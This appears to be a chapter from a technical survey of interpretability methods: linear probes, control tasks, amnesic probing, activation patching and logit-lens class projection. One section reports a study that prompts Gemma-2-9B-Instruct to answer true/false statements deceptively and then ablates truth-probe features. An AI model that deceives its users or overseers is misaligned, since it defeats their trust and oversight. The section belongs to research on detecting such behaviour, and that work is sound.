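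Pimentel and colleagues propose replacing control tasks with *control functions*, which process the hidden states and leave the labels unchanged. One such function removes from a word's hidden state everything that came from the rest of the sentence. The result cannot hold more information than the original, so the difference shows how much the context contributes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the hidden states are equivalent if the control is random.

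A probe has to be limited to show where in a network a class becomes readable, and the limit defines what "readable" means. By the data processing inequality, the accuracy of a perfect probe that reads whole layers could only stay flat or fall with depth. A powerful enough probe on the pixels is just another image classifier. Restricting the probe to linear classifiers makes some sense for image networks because their own last step is linear. If a linear probe succeeds after block 6, a new last step could classify the image at that depth. But the remaining blocks are not linear and may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

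Pimentel and colleagues have the stronger case when the claim is that information is absent. Suppose a linear probe on [CLS] cannot detect the zebra after block 3. The information may not have arrived from the image tokens, or it may be there in a form that the probe cannot separate. If a large MLP with plenty of training pictures also fails, the first explanation becomes more likely. The choice of probe may also matter less for comparisons between scores than for the scores themselves. Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained and random weights in 20 combinations of network and layer. In 18 of them, their simplest and their largest decoders gave the same result for which weights preserved more of the input.

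### How the choice of probe moves the layer curve

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about linear readability is well defined only for a particular network, layer, set of inputs, label and error tolerance. The label alone can make a large difference. On a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes scored 62% to 75% when the labels for pieces were "black" and "white", but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Even when a claim specifies all five, three choices about the probe can change the layer at which a class seems to appear.

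- *Probe family.* Suppose a class counts as readable once a probe gets half the pictures right. An MLP that can imitate any linear probe will, with enough data, pass that mark at the same layer or an earlier one.
- *Regularisation.* A common way to prevent memorisation is to penalise large weights. But a probe needs large weights to pick up a small difference between hidden states, so one fixed penalty puts layers with small values at a disadvantage. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided this by rescaling every dimension to the same spread and choosing the penalty for each probe separately, without using the examples on which they scored it.
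- *Sample size.* In late layers, where the hidden states of each class often bunch together, a few pictures per class may be enough. Middle layers may need many more, so a small training set can make the class seem to appear later than it does with a large one.

To use invented numbers again, the zebra might be readable after block 5 instead of block 6 if the probe is an MLP, or only after block 8 if the probe is trained on ten pictures per class. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that probing studies report control-task results and repeat measurements with different random seeds and data splits. A study that names a layer should also redraw its curve with another probe family, several penalties and several training-set sizes, and report the range of layers where the crossing point falls.

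## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

If a probe on the [CLS] token passes every check for memorisation and shortcuts, it shows what a researcher's classifier can recover from the hidden states. But the network's later layers have their own weights and may not respond to the directions the probe found. For example, a probe might detect dry grass from the [CLS] token of the zebra photograph, even if the grass has no effect on the zebra logit.

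### Properties that cannot help with the task

Networks keep information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on data where a chosen property could not help with the task, then probing for that property.

Ravichander and colleagues studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard training set, MultiNLI, has 392,702 sentence pairs. They kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help to tell one answer from another. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equally large random sample of MultiNLI, in which tense varied. Then they froze both networks and trained small MLP probes to tell past from present in a separate set of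 sentences. They repeated the experiment for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object, keeping only singulars.

These are the probe accuracies, in per cent, for one of their four architectures, a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the words of a sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Varied in the network's training data | Constant in the network's training data |
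|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The largest gap across the four architectures was 2.6 points. Memorising words cannot explain the probes' scores, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not appear in the training sentences.

Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random vectors, accuracy was similar whether tense varied in the training data (63.8%) or stayed constant (63.1%). The constant-tense set probably included some sentences in other tenses, because the rules that sorted sentences by tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels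 only 89% of the time.

An artificial task avoids that problem. Here the networks compared two strings of the letters a and b, and had to decide whether both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues then inserted a c somewhere after the first letter, in one of four ways:

- into half of all strings, at random;
- into the first string of a pair if it began with a, which by itself reveals nothing about the answer;
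- into either string if it began with a, which gives a partial clue;
- into both strings whenever their first letters matched, which gives the answer away.

Probes detected the c well above chance in all four cases, including the random one. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less information about it but did the main task equally well, so spare capacity may partly explain why the information was kept. These networks were all recurrent or simpler, not transformers. But one clear case is enough to show that a probe can find information a network doesn't use. A vision transformer may also carry properties that don't affect its answer, possibly including the artistic style that probes can recover from [CLS] tokens.

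### Removing what the probe found

If a network uses a property, taking that property out of its hidden states should change its answers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test and applied it to BERT, a language model from 2018 that predicts words from their context. The test has five steps:

1. Save the hidden states from one layer and label each one with the property, such as the word's part of speech.
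2. Train a linear probe to predict the labels.
3. Remove the probe's directions from every hidden state.
4. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new probe is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label.
5. Run the rest of the network on the cleaned hidden states and compare its answers with the original ones.

Steps 2 to 4 are the iterative nullspace projection of Ravfogel and colleagues. With two labels, each round removes one direction. With more labels, the probe's weight table W has one row per label, and each round produces a state h′ for which W h′ = 0. The old probe then gives the same output for every state. A new probe can often still distinguish states using other directions, so the procedure has to repeat.

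Deleting directions can damage a network regardless of what information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues compared the results with those from deleting the same number of random directions. As a second control, they gave the network the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained its output step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage.

The main results come from BERT's last layer and are percentages, except for the number of directions. BERT could see the word it had to name, so it was right 94% of the time before any removal.

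| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

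BERT clearly uses parts of speech to predict words. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech labels lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions, and accuracy recovered fully when the network received the labels again. A probe found the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common label, but removing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. The results for grammatical relations are hard to interpret because the procedure deleted nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions.

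Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the loss from removal (the rank correlation was about 0.09 in size, with a p-value of 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The result also depends on how the probes are scored. Always guessing the most common label gives 86% accuracy for types of name but only 11% for grammatical relations. Subtracting these baselines from the probe scores gives a correlation of 0.77 with the loss. But the loss also rises in the same order as the number of directions removed, so we cannot tell from the table which property matters more. Elazar and colleagues don't rank the properties, for much the same reason. The phrase boundaries better support their case against inferring use from readability.

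They then removed properties from one layer at a time and ran the layers above it. In one version they hid the word, as BERT's original training did, so that the network had to infer it from context. Removing the 12 parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes predicted them accurately only towards the last layers. With the word visible, probes scored above 80% at every layer, but removal did the most harm at layer 11, where the network's score fell by 41 points. The probe scores would not have identified the layers where removal did the most harm in either version.

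However, removal at an early layer did not always last. With the word visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal after removal from any of the first seven layers. The procedure removes only what linear probes can find, so the later layers could apparently rebuild the parts of speech from what was left.

### When removal takes too much

A probe's direction may encode other features besides the property it was trained to predict. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under ideal conditions, and that removing the direction to test whether a network uses the property can then give a false positive.

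A small invented example shows how. Suppose hidden states have just two numbers, one for grass and one for stripes, each positive if the picture contains the thing and negative if not. A classifier answers "zebra" whenever the stripes number is positive and ignores the grass. A researcher now trains a linear probe for grass on six pictures, with these values for (grass, stripes):

(1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5), (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1), (−3, −1)

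The grass number alone sorts all six pictures correctly, and the two closest pictures are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that uses grass + 0.5 × stripes also sorts them all correctly, but its closest pictures are 1.12 away. A training method that maximises this distance, called the *margin*, therefore selects the second probe. The stripes increase the margin without improving accuracy, because grass and stripes go together in the two pictures that are hardest to separate.

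Removing the probe's direction moves a zebra on grass from (3, 1) to (0.2, −0.4). Its stripes number is now negative, so the classifier no longer outputs "zebra". A zebra on bare ground moves from (−3, 1) to (−1, 2) and keeps its label. The classifier's output did not depend on grass until the removal mixed the two numbers, so someone using this test would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on grass.

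The general proof shows that a margin-maximising linear probe will use unrelated features if they separate the labels of the examples closest to the boundary. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier results showing that ordinary probes, trained with cross-entropy, approach the same solution when a linear boundary can separate the labels and training runs long enough.

They also tested real language classifiers, which they first trained on data in which a property never varied, much as Ravichander and colleagues had, so that the classifiers could not learn to use it. Iteratively removing that property should then have had no effect. In one test, the classifier had to detect contradictions between two sentences, and the property was the presence of words like "never" and "nobody". Removal reduced the classifier to guessing, except when the property and the correct answer were uncorrelated in the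 data for the removal probes. On an artificial task, accuracy eventually fell to 50% even without such a correlation, but it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping the removal early can still leave the classifier more dependent on the property than it was at the start. Kumar and colleagues tested this in the artificial task, with 80% agreement between the two labels. At the step where accuracy first dropped, changing the property in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25%, more than before the removal.

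The comparison with random directions doesn't protect against this error. If a probe's direction for grass also partly captures stripes, removing it will erase much more information about stripes than removing a random direction would, so the network will seem to rely on grass. It helps to train the probe on as many striped animals without grass as with it. Kumar and colleagues also recommend running any removal method on a classifier known not to use the property. If the method makes that classifier depend on the property, its results on other networks are weak evidence.

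### When removal takes too little

Many studies remove only one direction, but Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that this usually leaves the property in place. The networks tracked values that a researcher can compute exactly, such as whether a string has so far contained an odd number of ones (parity) or how deeply its brackets are nested. Jiang removed the probe's direction and then trained a new probe on what was left. On a transformer's first layer, accuracy for bracket depth was 1.000 before and after the removal. On the last layer of Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent network, accuracy for parity went from 0.987 to 0.988.

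Jiang explains this with a hidden state that holds the same value twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, removing the probe's direction gives (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. The network's answers collapse if the later layers use the first copy and stay the same if they use the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs y, because y is still in the hidden state.

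In the bracket transformer, removing one direction reduced the network's accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe could still read the depth as well as before. For parity and a task of combining permutations, removing one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. A researcher might take this as a sign that the networks did not use those values.

Iterative removal reversed that second conclusion. Jiang removed up to 100 of the 128 dimensions in five architectures. On the parity and permutation tasks, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of architecture and task. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. In seven of the ten combinations, at least some runs reached the 100-direction limit before the probes fell to chance, so complete removal might have reduced accuracy further.

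But one Mamba network still solved the parity task with no loss of performance after 23 directions were removed, even though a new probe then scored 0.514, close to the chance level of 0.5. The network presumably held the value in a form that linear probes could not read. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an unchanged output does not prove that a network didn't use a property, because the network may also store the property in several places or reach its answer by another route.

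The layer where a probe works best may not be the one where removal does the most damage, which matters for locating a decision. Jiang retrained two larger language models on the bracket task and removed one direction at a time from each layer. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, numbering the layers from 0, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removal did the most damage at layer 7, with a loss of 30 points. In the 24-layer Mamba-130M, the corresponding layers were 23 and 19. The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain, because their standard deviation across four training runs was almost 20 points. By Jiang's own argument, they also measure only how much losing one direction harms a network. Even complete removal would not locate the computation, because a layer can carry a value that an earlier layer computed.

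### Which part of a probe's direction matters

Even when a direction affects the output, a small part of it may produce most of the effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, a preprint from September 2026, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues split a truth probe for Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into parts. They gave the model true and false factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". At layer 20, the probe separated true statements from false ones with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect ranking.

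They split the hidden states with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Each of this autoencoder's 16,384 features has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ, and most activations are zero on any given input. If w is the probe's direction, the probe's score w · h is roughly the sum of each feature's contribution, fᵢ(w · dᵢ).

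Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction lines up with the probe. The other used gradients to estimate how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the gap between the logits for "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, although chance would give fewer than one.

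They then deleted groups of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the hidden state, and counted how often the answer changed. Deleting features near the top of both rankings changed up to 27% of answers. Deleting an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. The gap was smaller in the robustness checks. Over five repeats with 23 features in each group, the rates were 10.5% for features high in both rankings, 5.9% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested the deletions on the other half, the rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%.

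A further comparison used 16 features in every group, averaged over five repeats:

| Features deleted | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's score, counting activation | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest by gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The top group came from a procedure that selected a few features that could together reproduce the probe's score, without using any information about the model's answers. Its features changed almost as many answers as deleting the whole probe direction, which changed 18.1%. The paper's title therefore overstates the gap somewhat, since this probe's direction affected the answers, and the probe and the activations together were enough to find effective features. Alignment alone is a poor way to judge features because a well-aligned feature that is rarely active contributes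 little.

The effect also may not concern truth itself. In one test with 800 statements, deleting 16 features from the group high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of a truth signal that favoured "True", but features that merely favour the word "True" could produce the same pattern. Deleting more features did not always have more effect. The share of answers changed peaked at 31% with 96 features deleted and fell to 10% with 126, because the additional features pushed the answer the other way. All these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

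### Swapping hidden states between pictures

Activation patching replaces the hidden states of tokens in one picture with hidden states that the network produced for another picture, instead of deleting part of each vector. The test therefore does not depend on a probe finding the right directions. If the network's answer moves towards its answer for the second picture, the swapped tokens influenced the answer at that depth.

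The counting study by Huang and Chang shows what the method adds to probing. Their network was a Base vision transformer with patches 32 pixels wide. Each picture held one to ten shapes, with squares filling one patch and rectangles filling three. In the basic pair, one picture had a square and a rectangle, and the other was a copy without the rectangle. The network output 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Huang and Chang swapped tokens at each of the 12 layers and tracked the difference between the logits for 2 and 1.

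Copying the rectangle's tokens into the one-shape picture changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying the blank patches over the rectangle changed it from 2 to 1. Both interventions worked only in early layers. One would expect this if the early layers mostly record what is in each patch.

An identical square appeared at the same place in both pictures, but in the middle layers, copying its token from the two-shape picture still changed the answer for the one-shape picture to 2, and the reverse swap changed 2 to 1. By that depth, the square's token evidently held information about the rest of the picture. Probes decoded the count well from these tokens only in the final layers, where swaps no longer affected the answer.

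Probes could read the count from the [CLS] token several layers before swapping that token had an effect. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the attention layers in between are still copying information from the image tokens into [CLS]. If so, a probe on [CLS] would detect a running count that later layers can still revise.

Tests on pictures with more shapes suggest that the middle-layer tokens carry only part of the count. In one test, the original picture had a rectangle and two squares, and the other picture had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's tokens from the original into the other picture at layers 7 or 8, counting from 0, raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. With four shapes in the original, copying the tokens of the rectangle and one square raised the answer to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but no swap restored the count of 4.

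Huang and Chang tested one network on artificial pictures in which every shape fitted the patch grid exactly, and they checked the pattern on only 20 pairs. Their dataset had only 1,000 pictures, 750 of them for training. With 768 numbers per token, a linear probe can memorise that many examples, so the poor accuracy on middle-layer object tokens may partly reflect a shortage of data. This doubt does not affect the middle-layer [CLS] result, where the probe did well.

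### What a swap leaves open

Patching shows that a token influences the answer but not what the token contains. When the square's token changed the count, it might have carried a rough estimate of the total, a sign that another shape was present, or some intermediate result that means nothing until a later layer processes it. Huang and Chang make this point and recommend using probes alongside patching. The two methods can disagree because a probe tests for one named label, while patching transfers everything in the vector.

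According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the result also depends on which layer, component and token position the researcher chooses. For images, the choice of the second picture matters too. If both pictures show an animal standing in grass, swapping their background tokens may change nothing even if the network relies on grass, because the tokens are nearly the same. A negative result for one token is also weak evidence if other tokens carry the same information.

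Patching and removal can give opposite impressions of the same layer. In Jiang's retrained Mamba-130M, swapping the hidden state at one position in layer 22 restored 97.5% of the difference between the logits for two parity inputs, yet removing a single probe direction from any layer had no clear effect on parity. Swapping tests whether a hidden state is enough to produce an answer, while removal tests whether the answer depends on the part removed. A layer can pass the first test and seem unnecessary by the second if it encodes the same value along many directions.

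A researcher can narrow a swap down to what a probe reads. If u is the probe's direction, with length 1, and the aim is to give a horse picture the "zebra" value, then the new hidden state is

h_new = h_horse + ((h_zebra − h_horse) · u) u

The patched token keeps everything from the horse picture except the component along u, which comes from the zebra picture. If the network's answer changes from "horse" to "zebra", the change came through u, the direction the probe found. Neither a probe score nor a swap of the whole token could show this.

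Even a swap that changes the answer may not show that the network normally uses the direction to tell zebras from horses. Jiang cites 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues, who found that a swap within a few directions can change the output through a normally dormant pathway.

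## Reading hidden layers with the network's own output matrix

Every probe needs labels that a researcher chooses in advance, and its results may not reflect how the network does its own task. The Bau Lab, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, gives both points in its course material as reasons to read hidden states without an outside classifier. Class projection instead applies an image classifier's own trained output matrix, E, to its earlier hidden states.

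### One matrix for every token and block

For vision transformers, Vilas and colleagues define class projection as

p = E · x

where x is the hidden state of any token after any block, and p holds one score per class. The multiplication works at every depth because the residual stream never changes width. The hidden states of ResNet-50 do change width, so its E fits only the last three of the "add" layers that Alain and Bengio probed.

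Training applies E only at the end of the network, so the scores it produces for earlier layers are not necessarily meaningful, even though the widths match. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between writing systems, therefore limits this analysis to the last ten layers and treats the scores as a sign of what can be decoded rather than as direct evidence of causes.

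Projection needs only one pass of the pictures through the network and one multiplication per hidden state. Training a separate probe for each of 197 tokens after each of 12 blocks would mean fitting 2,364 classifiers. Projection also has no weights to fit, so it cannot memorise labels and doesn't raise the concerns that led to control tasks. However, it covers only the classes that have a row in E, while a probe can be trained on any label.

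### What each layer adds to a logit

Because the residual stream is a sum, so are the class scores. Leaving the final normalisation aside for the moment, the scores of [CLS] after block b are

E · x(b) = E · x(0) + E · attention₁ + E · MLP₁ + … + E · attention_b + E · MLP_b

where x(0) is the starting vector and each later term comes from the output of one layer. Here are invented numbers for a small network with two blocks:

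| Part of the [CLS] state | Added to zebra | Zebra so far | Added to horse | Horse so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attention, block 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| MLP, block 1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Attention, block 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| MLP, block 2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The "so far" columns show the class projection at each depth. Horse leads after block 1, and the attention layer of block 2 puts zebra ahead. The "added" columns show the projection of each layer's output by itself, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls *direct logit attribution*.

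Only differences between the class logits affect the answer, because softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount. The first attention layer adds 0.5 to zebra but 0.6 to horse, so it moves the answer slightly towards horse, which a researcher who looked only at the zebra column would miss.

The attributions also leave out indirect effects. The second attention layer may add 2.0 to zebra only because the MLP of block 1 wrote something useful into the image tokens. What a layer writes into an image token enters the sum only when an attention layer carries it into [CLS], and all of it then counts as that attention layer's contribution. So a layer can have a direct contribution of zero and still be necessary for the answer.

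### The final normalisation and the bias

Real vision transformers do not multiply the residual stream by E directly. They first apply layer normalisation, which for one token x is

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m)/s + β

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the token's own 768 numbers, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Most networks then add a learned bias for each class. Putting these steps together, the logit of class c is

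z_c = (w_c · x)/s + k_c

where w_c is the row of E for class c, multiplied entry by entry by γ and then shifted so that its entries average zero. (The shift does the same job as subtracting m from the token.) The constant k_c combines the bias with the contribution of β. Each part of this formula affects class projection differently.

The vector γ can change which class ranks first. Suppose a state is (3, 2), the zebra row is (1, 0) and the horse row is (0, 1). Ignoring the shift, the raw scores are 3 for zebra and 2 for horse. If γ is (0.5, 1), they become 1.5 and 2, so horse ranks first. A projection that leaves out γ can therefore give the wrong order even at the last block.

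Dividing by s affects all classes equally, but s depends on everything in the residual stream. Suppose a layer raises w_zebra · x from 2 to 3 and also doubles s from 1 to 2. The layer's direct contribution is positive, yet the normalised zebra score falls from 2 to 1.5. To split the final logit into exact contributions, a researcher has to divide every layer's output by the s of the final state. If the researcher instead projects each hidden state as if it were the last one, using its own s, the change in score from one layer to the next no longer equals what the layer added.

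The constant k_c is the same for every picture and does not belong to any layer. When a hidden state barely favours any class, k_c can decide the ranking, so the same few classes rank highest whatever the picture shows. Language models show a somewhat similar pattern. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used a tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, and found that the words ranked first in early layers are mostly very common ones. Constants that favour common words could produce this pattern, but the early hidden states may also favour those words.

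*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, reads the residual stream twice per layer, before attention and before the MLP. It normalises every state before multiplying by the output matrix, whereas the formula in *Understanding AI from the Inside* has no normalisation.

The equations of Vilas and colleagues omit both the normalisation and the bias. The README of their code, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists the source of the trained networks as timm, a library of image models whose standard vision transformers have both. The formula as published would therefore not reproduce those networks' logits, even for [CLS] after the last block. Anyone repeating the analysis can check their version by projecting that final state, which should give exactly the network's output.

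### Scoring the rank of the correct class

Logits from different layers are hard to compare because their scale changes with depth. Vilas and colleagues therefore look only at the rank of the correct class. They adapted a measure that Brunner and colleagues had introduced for language transformers, and define the *class identifiability* of a token as

r = 1 − (number of classes ranked above the correct one) / (number of classes)

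With 1,000 classes, a token that ranks the correct class first scores 1. If three classes rank above the correct one, the score is 1 − 3/1,000 = 0.997. The paper gives the range as 0 to 1, but the lowest possible score is 0.001, since at most 999 classes can rank above the correct one. In a random order, an average of 499.5 classes rank above it, so the average score is about 0.5.

High scores can sound more impressive than they are. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a score of 0.9 still leaves 100 classes ranked above the correct one. About 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. If a token encoded "dog" but nothing about the breed, so that all the breeds ranked above every other class in random order, the correct breed would have about 60 others ahead of it on average, for a score of 0.94.

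The mean score over tokens does not show how many tokens rank the correct class first. With 1,000 classes, the mean is 0.95 if nine tokens out of ten rank the correct class first and the tenth is at chance. It is also 0.95 if all ten tokens have 50 classes ahead of the correct one. Vilas and colleagues separate such cases with the *identifiability rate*, the percentage of tokens that score exactly 1, which is 90% in the first case and 0% in the second. Random ordering gives a rate of 0.1% and a mean score of about 0.5.

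The score also depends on the number of classes. If three classes rank ahead of the correct one, the score is 0.997 on ImageNet and 0.97 on CIFAR-100. Because it uses only ranks, a correct class that leads by 0.01 scores the same as one that leads by 10, so the score is a poor guide to how easily a later layer could reverse the order.

### Where the method came from

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post. Much of the early research in this field appeared on blogs and forums rather than in journals, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025). Nostalgebraist applied the output step of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to the hidden states of earlier layers, and the resulting word predictions often made intuitive sense. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, predictions usually start out diffuse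 in early layers and become narrower towards the final output.

Geva and colleagues took the idea inside the MLP in two papers from 2021 and 2022, which Vilas and colleagues name as a model for their own work. An MLP's output for one token is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. In a Base vision transformer, which has 3,072 of them per MLP, it is

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₃₀₇₂v₃₀₇₂

An MLP layer adds a weighted sum of vectors, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, to the stream (plus a constant). Each weight aⱼ reflects how well the token matches a learned pattern, called a *key*. Each vector vⱼ, called a *value*, is what the MLP adds when that pattern is present. Multiplying a value by the output matrix gives the words or classes it promotes. One key in a language model responded to text about TV shows, and its value promoted words like "episode" and "season". The values are part of the network's weights, so a researcher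 can project them without running any input. Their effect on a particular input still depends on the weights aⱼ.

Vilas and colleagues note that many language models use the same matrix to turn words into vectors and to turn vectors back into word scores, so the first hidden states are already in a form that relates to the output. A vision transformer uses separate matrices for its input and output, so nothing in the design ties the early image tokens to the class prototypes. Vilas and colleagues nonetheless found that the correct class rises in the ranking with depth.

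The idea was applied to images before the logit lens. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) attached a ResNet's final classifier to its earlier blocks. Their main network, trained on CIFAR-10, had 54 blocks in three stages of 18, with 16, 32 and 64 feature maps. The final classifier fits only hidden states with 64 maps, so they read the 18 blocks of the last stage. Accuracy rose very gradually from block to block. At each block they applied the network's complete last step, which normalises the hidden state, sets negative numbers to zero and averages over locations before applying E.

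They also looked at borderline pictures, for which a change of less than 10% in probability would make the network's answer right or wrong. Over the last five blocks, overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the next block corrected the network's answers for many of the borderline pictures. For those pictures, the block at which the correct class first takes the lead depends on a small shift in scores, so it is weak evidence that the network decided there.

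### Why earlier layers might be readable

Training compares only the final output with the correct label. Jastrzębski and colleagues offer a reason why blocks might still move hidden states towards the right class one step at a time. Let L(h) be the loss the network would have if its final classifier read the hidden state h directly. If each block makes only a small change, then

final loss ≈ L(hᵢ) + Fᵢ · ∇L(hᵢ) + Fᵢ₊₁ · ∇L(hᵢ₊₁) + …

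where Fᵢ is what block i adds, and ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the final loss, so it favours additions that point against the gradient. If the classifier were just E followed by softmax, the direction against the gradient would be

e_correct − (p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …)

where e_c is the prototype of class c and p_c its current probability. Moving that way means moving towards the correct prototype and away from the average of all prototypes, weighted by their probabilities. Class projection would pick up exactly this kind of movement.

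In four kinds of ResNet, the additions did point against the gradient on average, most strongly in the later blocks. But in two of the networks, the first few blocks made changes up to twice the size of the hidden state they received, and the approximation behind the argument fails for changes that large. Even when the changes are small, training only minimizes the sum of the terms, so a network could leave the projected scores flat or make them worse through its middle blocks and still end with a low loss if the last few blocks made up for it.

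A theory from 2026 starts from the architecture instead. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the parts of a transformer communicate largely through linear steps, and that this forces the information they exchange into fixed directions. Their *Invariant Subspace Necessity* theorem concerns any feature that a linear step can read from the hidden states. It holds that the information this step uses lies in one subspace (a fixed set of directions), whatever the context. For an image classifier, the proof comes down to one line. If two pictures have the same zebra logit, then

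e_zebra · h₁ = e_zebra · h₂, so e_zebra · (h₁ − h₂) = 0

and the two hidden states can differ only at right angles to the zebra row. The theorem is correct in this form, but it adds little to its own premise, which is that a linear step can already read the feature. The stated assumptions also leave out the final normalisation, although the paper names GPT-2 and LLaMA as models that satisfy them, and both have one.

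To test the idea, Saurez and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 (a form of arithmetic with remainders) and replaced its linear output step with an MLP. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. So a network with a nonlinear output step can store its answer in a form that no linear probe can read. With a linear output step, this could not happen at the last layer, because the output step would itself be a successful linear classifier. The experiment doesn't test whether the same holds in earlier layers.

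The theorem likewise applies across contexts, not across layers. Saurez and colleagues also compared hidden states for a class name, such as "France", with those for descriptions that avoid the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA 3 8B, the hidden states for the name were closer to those for descriptions of its own class than to those for other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset. Each comparison was made within one attention head, so it cannot show that different layers share directions.

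The residual stream does make it useful for layers to share them. Anything an early layer writes along the zebra row stays in the sum and reaches E unless a later layer cancels it, so a network can get the right answer by writing the class there early. But an early layer can also write the class along a direction that E ignores, because each attention head reads the stream through its own matrix, which may pick up that direction. A later layer can then move the class onto the rows of E.

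### Two networks that projection cannot tell apart

A constructed example shows what this means for both tools. Two tiny networks sort pictures into classes A and B, and their hidden states have three numbers, one for each axis. At some layer, both networks hold (0, 1, 1) for every picture of class A and (0, −1, −1) for every picture of class B. Their output matrix reads only the first axis, with the row (1, 0, 0) for A and (−1, 0, 0) for B. The networks differ in the next layer, which is also the last:

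- Network 1 copies axis 3 into axis 1.
- Network 2 copies axis 2 into axis 1.

In both networks, the final state is (1, 1, 1) for class A and (−1, −1, −1) for class B, so both always classify correctly. Before the copying, projection gives both classes a score of 0 in both networks, because axis 1 is still 0. A linear probe scores 100% in both, because either axis 2 or axis 3 alone separates the classes. No other probe or projection at this layer could distinguish the networks either, because their hidden states and output matrices are identical.

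Setting axis 2 to zero does distinguish the two networks. For a picture of class A, the state becomes (0, 0, 1). Network 1 copies the 1 from axis 3 and still outputs A. Network 2 copies a 0, so its two classes get equal scores.

| Test before the copying layer | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Class projection | tie | tie |
| Answer for class A with axis 2 set to zero | A | tie |
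| Answer for class A with axis 2 taken from class B | A | B |
| Answer for class A with the probe's direction removed | tie | tie |

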